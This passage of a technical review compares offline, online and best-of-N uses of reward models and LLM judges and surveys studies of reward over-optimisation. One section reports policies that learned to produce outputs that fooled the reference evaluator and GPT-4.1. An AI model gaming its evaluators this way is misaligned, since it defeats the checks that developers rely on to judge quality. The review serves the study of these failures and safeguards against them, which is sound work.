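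*Reward Reasoning Model* shows that a generative judge can work for both filtering and online training, but not which use suits it better. For DPO, the judge labelled 80,000 pairs of stored answers to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 18.3 to 55.4. Labels from the 7-billion-parameter judge raised it to 53.8, and those from GPT-4o to 51.9, though the error margins overlap.

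For GRPO, the policy was a different 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. It wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge compared each answer with four others chosen at random. The rewards were Elo ratings computed from these comparisons. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training, although the judge had no reference answers. The two results can't be ranked because the policies, prompts and benchmarks all differed.

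### Do fixed answers go out of date?

The usual explanation for the online advantage is that a fixed dataset stops matching the policy, and Peng and colleagues suggest the same for their own results. Once the policy clearly ranks a stored pair correctly, DPO gives that pair little weight, so the policy learns almost nothing more from it. The policy also starts to write answers that the dataset doesn't cover. Tang and colleagues found that even their trained policies ranked pairs of their own new answers no better than chance, so the policies could still have learned a lot from fresh pairs.

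Their main comparison gave offline training more accurate feedback. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judgement, labelled the stored pairs directly, while online training used a 770-million-parameter model trained on those labels. Online training still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

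Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider variety of answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new copy of the policy on them. Using the original order repeats the online run, because the copy starts from the same weights and trains on the same pairs at the same points. In random order, the pairs worked little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, and the policy also has to train on the pairs while they are still relevant to the answers it produces.

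Shuffling the order slightly did not hurt performance, which fell only when the order became much more random. This agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that answers a few steps old worked as well as new ones.

Training offline on better answers didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which both answers to each prompt came from the final online policy, which was much better than the starting one. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting policy. This conflicts with the theory behind offline methods, which predicts a policy at least slightly better than the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the dataset covers every possible answer.

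### Do a policy's own mistakes teach more?

A rejected answer may be most useful when the policy is likely to produce it, because lowering the probability of a common mistake leaves more probability for better answers. If the policy almost never produces an answer, making it even less likely hardly changes what users see.

The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, whose policy gained 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the rejected answers in a tenth of the data came from the policy itself. Tang and colleagues also found that the source of the answers mattered. They compared two datasets of answer pairs. One paired answers from the starting policy with answers from an early online policy, and the other paired answers from an early online policy with answers from a late one. Both datasets contained clear differences in quality, but the one that included the starting policy's answers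 worked much better.

That experiment doesn't show whether the starting policy's answers have to be the rejected ones. They were probably rejected in most pairs, but they also kept the whole dataset closer to what the policy was likely to write. The benefit might come from training against the policy's own mistakes or simply from training on text similar to its own.

Using more of the sampled answers seems to matter less than using fresh ones. In the mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer to a problem with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each at random, but this made no substantial difference. Fresh answers can apparently produce the gain even when the policy trains on only two per prompt.

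### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) attributes the online advantage to the generation-verification gap. Suppose human preferences follow a fairly simple rule that is easy to check but hard to satisfy. A reward model can learn the rule from relatively few labels, and online training then searches for a policy that satisfies it. Offline training has to find one directly from the same labels, which leaves many more candidates to choose from. If checking an answer were as hard as writing one, the online advantage should disappear.

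Results from Tang and colleagues support part of this argument. Their preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while policies of the same size peaked at about 70% when their implicit rewards were used to pick the better answer. Judging does seem easier to learn with a separate model. The comparison isn't entirely even, however, because the preference models could read both answers together, whereas a policy's implicit reward scores each one separately.

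Making the policy a better classifier doesn't close the gap between offline and online training. Among the offline policies, accuracy on stored pairs had little relation to the quality of the answers they wrote. The online policies wrote better answers but classified fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly. Training can also widen the margin between the chosen and rejected answers without making the chosen answer more likely. Tang and colleagues saw the chosen answer's probability fall in every kind of run, most steeply in the offline ones.

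The argument is weaker when the judge already exists. Swamy and colleagues consider a fixed supply of human labels, which can train either a reward model or a policy. A developer with a ready-made judge can label as many offline pairs as the budget allows. But an offline policy must still extrapolate from those pairs to new answers, whereas in online training the judge evaluates the new answers directly. Direct evaluation helps only while the judge remains accurate on the new answers, and the preference models in Tang's experiments became less accurate as the online policy moved away from their training data.

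### When offline data come close

Chatbot Arena was an exception in several of Tang's experiments. On that dataset, offline training on the shuffled online pairs came close to the online result, so the right answers mattered more than their order. When the policy imitated the winner of each pair, ordinary offline training matched online training and sometimes beat it. With this loss, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training on the other datasets too. But collecting those pairs requires running online training first.

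When Tang and colleagues increased the policy's size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly but didn't close. The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the gap could be quite different at today's sizes.

The loss may matter as well. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the possibility that an offline method without DPO's weaknesses could change the balance in some settings, and proposes one called EXPO. But the gap between online and offline training remained in Tang's main experiments, which used a loss that gives the log-ratio margin a fixed target instead of rewarding ever-larger margins as DPO's does.

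Offline training is more competitive when the stored answers are close to what the judge would reward most. Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found no clear gain from online training in such cases. A weaker starting policy also has more room to improve from a fixed dataset, which may be why offline DPO tripled Qwen2.5-7B's Arena-Hard score in *Reward Reasoning Model*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, had already been through extensive DPO before Peng and colleagues trained it. Delta learning showed that even answers from unrelated models can help.

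Periodic refreshes look like the best option for a developer who wants most of the online gain at lower cost. The policy writes a batch of answers, the judge labels them, and training continues on those pairs until the next refresh. All the answers in a batch can be generated and judged in parallel, without waiting for each training step. The developer can also inspect the labels between batches, as with a fixed dataset. Refreshing every 100 steps worked for mathematics but not for chat, so the right interval depends on the task.

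### Paying for every query or paying once

Best-of-N needs no training, so comparing it with DPO or GRPO means weighing a small cost on every query against a large cost at the start. Let $c_s$ be the cost of sampling an answer and $c_j$ the cost of a verdict. If best-of-N uses $J$ verdicts per query, it costs

$$(N-1)c_s + J c_j$$

more than a single answer. If training costs $F$ in total, it becomes the cheaper option once the number of queries exceeds

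$$Q^* = \frac{F}{(N-1)c_s + J c_j}.$$

Suppose that sampling an answer and writing a verdict each take one unit of compute. Best-of-4 with pointwise scores then adds seven units to every query. Building an offline dataset with four candidates for each of 20,000 prompts takes 160,000 units, which is as much as best-of-4 adds over about 23,000 queries. One online pass over the same prompts with eight candidates each takes 320,000 units, which is as much as best-of-4 adds over about 46,000 queries. Updating the policy's weights adds to both training totals, so the true break-even points are higher.

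The judge calls in *Reward Reasoning Model* lead to a similar conclusion. Best-of-32 by knockout takes 31 comparisons per query, so the 80,000 comparisons behind the DPO dataset would cover only about 2,600 queries. GRPO used 32 comparisons per training prompt, about as many as best-of-32 uses per query. The break-even point is much higher for a large online run. The GRPO run in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used roughly 9.8 million verdicts, which would cover best-of-8 for 1.2 million queries, assuming that the run's batch size counts prompts. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but a company using a model for a few thousand internal reports might never reach it.

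These calculations assume that both methods improve the answers by the same amount, which no study here has shown. Best-of-N applies the judge to the user's actual prompt, whereas a trained policy has to generalise from its training prompts. But selection can't produce an answer better than the best candidate. In *Reward Reasoning Model*'s best-of-8 test on MATH, a majority vote without a judge reached 86.8%, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.4%, and perfect selection would have reached 91.7%. A better judge could therefore add at most 1.3 points, and any further improvement would have to come from more samples or a better policy.

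Best-of-N is also easier to change. A developer who finds a fault in the judge can replace the judge before the next query, but a policy trained on the faulty verdicts needs retraining. However, with best-of-N the user can't see an answer until the judge has finished. Developers can also combine the methods by training the policy first and then selecting among its answers. Selection will add less if training has made those answers more alike.

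## Where do a judge's errors do more damage?

Experiments support much of the argument that filtering is a safer use of a flawed judge than online training. Best-of-N can move only a bounded distance from the policy, and a fixed DPO dataset contains only answers that existed before training. Online training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, which can lead to over-optimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising while quality under the reference evaluator falls. But experiments also show that DPO over-optimises on fixed data and that online training can reach higher quality before it declines.

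### How far a flaw can spread

Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's answers has a flaw that leads the judge to wrongly rank it above all answers without the flaw. Best-of-N then returns a flawed answer whenever the candidates include one. By the same calculation as for coverage, this happens on 0.4% of prompts with four candidates and 6.2% with 64. Selection can make an answer at most N times as likely, and the bound on KL divergence reflects the same limit.

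Online reinforcement learning has no such limit. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the answer's lead in reward over the others. If the lead is 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which takes the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 96%. Without the penalty, the share can rise towards 100%.

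DPO is derived from the same objective, so its formula allows the same shift, and any protection has to come from the data. The judge cannot reward a flaw that no stored answer has, and the developer can look for flawed answers before training. But the policy still generalises from the stored pairs to everything else it might write, and no judge checks those outputs.

### The original curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using scalar reward models and GPT-3 policies. Human labels were too expensive for experiments on this scale, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human graders. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, using either best-of-N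 or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked how the large model scored the policies' answers.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The reference score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000.

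The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Selection needs many candidates to get that far, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the score peaked at 2 nats, which takes 19 candidates, the whole gain would disappear at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100.

The RL curve falls back to its starting level at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. Online training can cover that distance quickly. In Gao's runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the curve holds that far, a run that peaks at step 400 will have lost its whole gain by about step 1,090.

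The bound therefore protects best-of-N at ordinary values of N, but it doesn't mean that selection makes better use of the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N both improved and over-optimised faster than RL as KL divergence increased. When they compared the methods at the same reward-model score, RL started with a larger gap between that score and the reference score, but later reached a higher peak reference score. An online run can therefore give better answers than best-of-N if it stops near its peak, but worse ones if it continues for too long.

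Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. In the normal model used earlier for recovery, noise in the scores makes the gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. For quality to fall, the errors must be different among the highest-scoring answers, and a few bad answers with extremely high scores would be enough.

The quality of the reward model also depends on how much preference data it was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a newer law that accounts for this. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held both for best-of-N and for policy tilting, which shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers with higher rewards.

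### DPO over-optimises on fixed data

DPO trains without a separate reward model, yet its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the new summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao's RL curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

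With a weak KL constraint, most policies performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. They were still training on new pairs at that point, so repeating the same pairs too often can't have caused the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which leaves too much undetermined. It allows both stored answers to become less likely, and the lost probability then goes to answers outside the dataset, whether or not they are good. A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't harmful in itself, since win rates improved at first as it fell and declined only after it fell further.

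The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once. Its implicit rewards also depended more on length than the larger models' did, so a judge's length bias may do most harm when the policy is small. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking stored pairs was closely related to its win rate, so a developer using DPO needs to sample and evaluate new answers during training to detect over-optimisation, even though DPO itself doesn't require new answers.

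Tang and colleagues generally got better answers from online training than from training on fixed data at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so fixed data doesn't make a given amount of change safer.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues applied Gao's design to generative judges. They used OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the reference evaluator and trained Qwen3 judges of several sizes to predict its scores. Some judges wrote only a score, and others reasoned first. They then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

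Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their reference scores fell sharply. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but with larger judges the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

The main reasoning judges were first distilled from gpt-oss-120b, which means they learned to imitate its written reasoning, and then trained by reinforcement learning. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges, the policies' reference scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the team read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write outputs that misled the reference evaluator. The high scores were therefore not evidence of good answers, although they had made it seem that the reasoning judges had prevented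 over-optimisation.

These outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the grader for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The effect was weaker for the two Qwen policies.

The table compares several of the judges. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement with the reference evaluator, with 100 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance.

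| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' reference scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High, but misleading |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High, but misleading |

Agreement on fixed answers didn't predict what happened in training. The 8B judge trained only by reinforcement learning and the distilled 4B judge had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results under the reference evaluator. With the rubrics, the 14B judge had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still over-optimised.

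Distillation may have passed gpt-oss-120b's blind spots on to the judges along with its standards. If so, a policy that learned to exploit the judge would also exploit the evaluator meant to detect this.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the same judges as filters. The late jump in reference scores suggests that the original policies rarely or never wrote misleading outputs of this kind. If so, even a set of 64 samples would hardly ever contain one, and best-of-N would be much safer against this failure. A dataset of ordinary stored answers would be similarly protected. Both methods would lose this protection if the candidates came from a policy already trained against a similar judge.

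### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got a different result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges, which write just a verdict. Their reference evaluator was an answer-only Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out vote-based labels. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts and used those judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO.

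On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. When the judges were used to train policies, the answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight settings. The table shows the lead of the answer-only policy at its peak, in Elo points under the reference evaluator. A negative number means the reasoning judge's policy was ahead.

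| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight cover only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Another training run with the same settings could give a different result.

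The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peaks, an average of 130 points by the end of training compared with 60 for the others. In one run, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its reference rating fell from 803 to 501. Each evaluator has its own Elo scale, so only the directions of change are comparable.

Training a judge for longer could also make it a worse source of rewards. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of one reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. One possible reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while in policy training a consistent bias does more harm than scattered errors. The study didn't test whether this was the cause.

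The evidence that the answer-only policies wrote better stories is weak. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used another judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, to compare the best outputs in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), whereas the Elo leads in those settings predict about 60 wins. The check is inconclusive about which policy was better, but it suggests that the reference evaluator's large preference doesn't carry over to other judges.

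The study didn't test best-of-N. The more accurate reasoning judges could still be the better choice for selecting among answers from a fixed policy.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their reasoning judges learned in different ways. In Liu's study, the successful reasoning judges had imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone led to over-optimisation, as did the non-reasoning judges. Raychev's reasoning judges were also trained by reinforcement learning alone, and their reference evaluator wrote no reasoning for them to imitate. The studies therefore agree that a judge can learn to reach the right labels by reasoning and still be a poor source of rewards.

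In both studies, the judges that did best used the same format as the reference evaluator, which was reasoning before a verdict in Liu's study and a verdict alone in Raychev's. Judges that share the evaluator's format may also share some of its preferences on unfamiliar answers, a possibility that Raychev and colleagues raised but didn't test.

The tasks and algorithms differ too. Liu's policies answered general requests and trained with GRPO on expected scores, so the size of each score mattered. Raychev's policies wrote stories and trained with online DPO on verdicts from a judge that compared each pair in both orders. The program discarded pairs whose verdicts cancelled out, which removed some of the judge's least reliable labels from training.

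Raychev's runs were also much shorter. A policy generated roughly 177,000 answers over about 460 steps. Liu's policies generated between 7 and 56 times as many, depending on how the batch size is counted, and their misleading outputs became effective only late in the runs. A longer run on stories might have led to similar behaviour or just declined further.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

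Accuracy on fixed answers could be a good guide to selection even if it is a poor guide to online training. Malik and colleagues tested both with RewardBench 2. To test selection, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from the fine-tuned starting version of Tülu 3 8B and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its selections.

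This is a strong result, but the reward models varied widely in ability, which tends to raise a correlation. The result is weaker evidence of which of two good models would select better.

The team then used 17 scalar reward models to train the same Tülu policy with PPO. RewardBench 2 identified the worst reward models but didn't separate the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about level with Tülu's DPO version. That version averaged 60.3, compared with 54.1 before preference training.

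Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in RL. When the reward model and the policy started from different models, the policy often didn't improve, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Results were also worse when the two had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy's starting model, instead of using the finished reward model for RL.

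Selection is close to what the benchmark tests, because the reward model chooses from a fixed list of answers written by an unchanged policy. PPO changes the policy, and the benchmark contains none of the answers that the policy will write later. The PPO results also come from the best saved version of the policy in each run, so they show how useful a reward model can be but not how much damage it does if training continues. All 17 reward models in this test were scalar, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for generative judges in RL.

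### Which safeguards work?

Larger judges help in all the online experiments, but none of them removes the problem. In Gao's tests, larger reward models and more training data both raised reference scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped considerably, but going over the same data four times made no difference. In Raychev's tests with a 4B policy, the best judge was the largest answer-only model, at 14B, though the 14B reasoning judge trained a slightly worse policy than the 8B one.

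Early stopping limits the damage if the developer can tell when quality peaks. The developer can't rely on the judge's own score for this, because it keeps rising. The right moment to stop also varies between runs. Under Raychev's 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4B policy at around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end. In Gao's experiments, by contrast, larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. For best-of-N, capping the number of candidates also limits the damage and needs no monitoring during training.

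Choosing the best checkpoint is also best-of-N selection. Each of Raychev's runs had about 47 checkpoints, and the same reference evaluator was used both to pick the best one and to rate it. Some of the highest ratings will therefore be due to luck or evaluator errors, so a developer should check the chosen checkpoint with new prompts and a different evaluator.

KL penalties have given disappointing results. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the reference score, so it acted much like early stopping. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy over-optimised with all of them. In Raychev's tests with online DPO, weaker regularisation did better, with a peak reference rating of about 380 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$. These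 runs were short, so a tight constraint may have held back improvement more than it prevented damage.

Changing the offline loss was more effective. One alternative that Rafailov and colleagues tested, IPO, sets a fixed target for the margin between chosen and rejected answers, as does the loss in Tang's main experiments. Policies trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference policy, and the largest of them showed little or no over-optimisation.

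All of these safeguards depend on an evaluator that isn't vulnerable to the same errors as the judge. Using a different model isn't always enough, as GPT-4.1's failure on Arena-Hard shows. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference evaluator's prompt to target the misleading outputs, and the evaluator still missed them. They recommend using several judges, updating the prompts and rubrics during training, and training judges on adversarial examples, but they didn't test these measures.

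Human checks can be fairly small, like those Reflection used to recalibrate its judges. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the misleading policy's answers and found the same strategy in all of them, so they would have found it in a much smaller sample.
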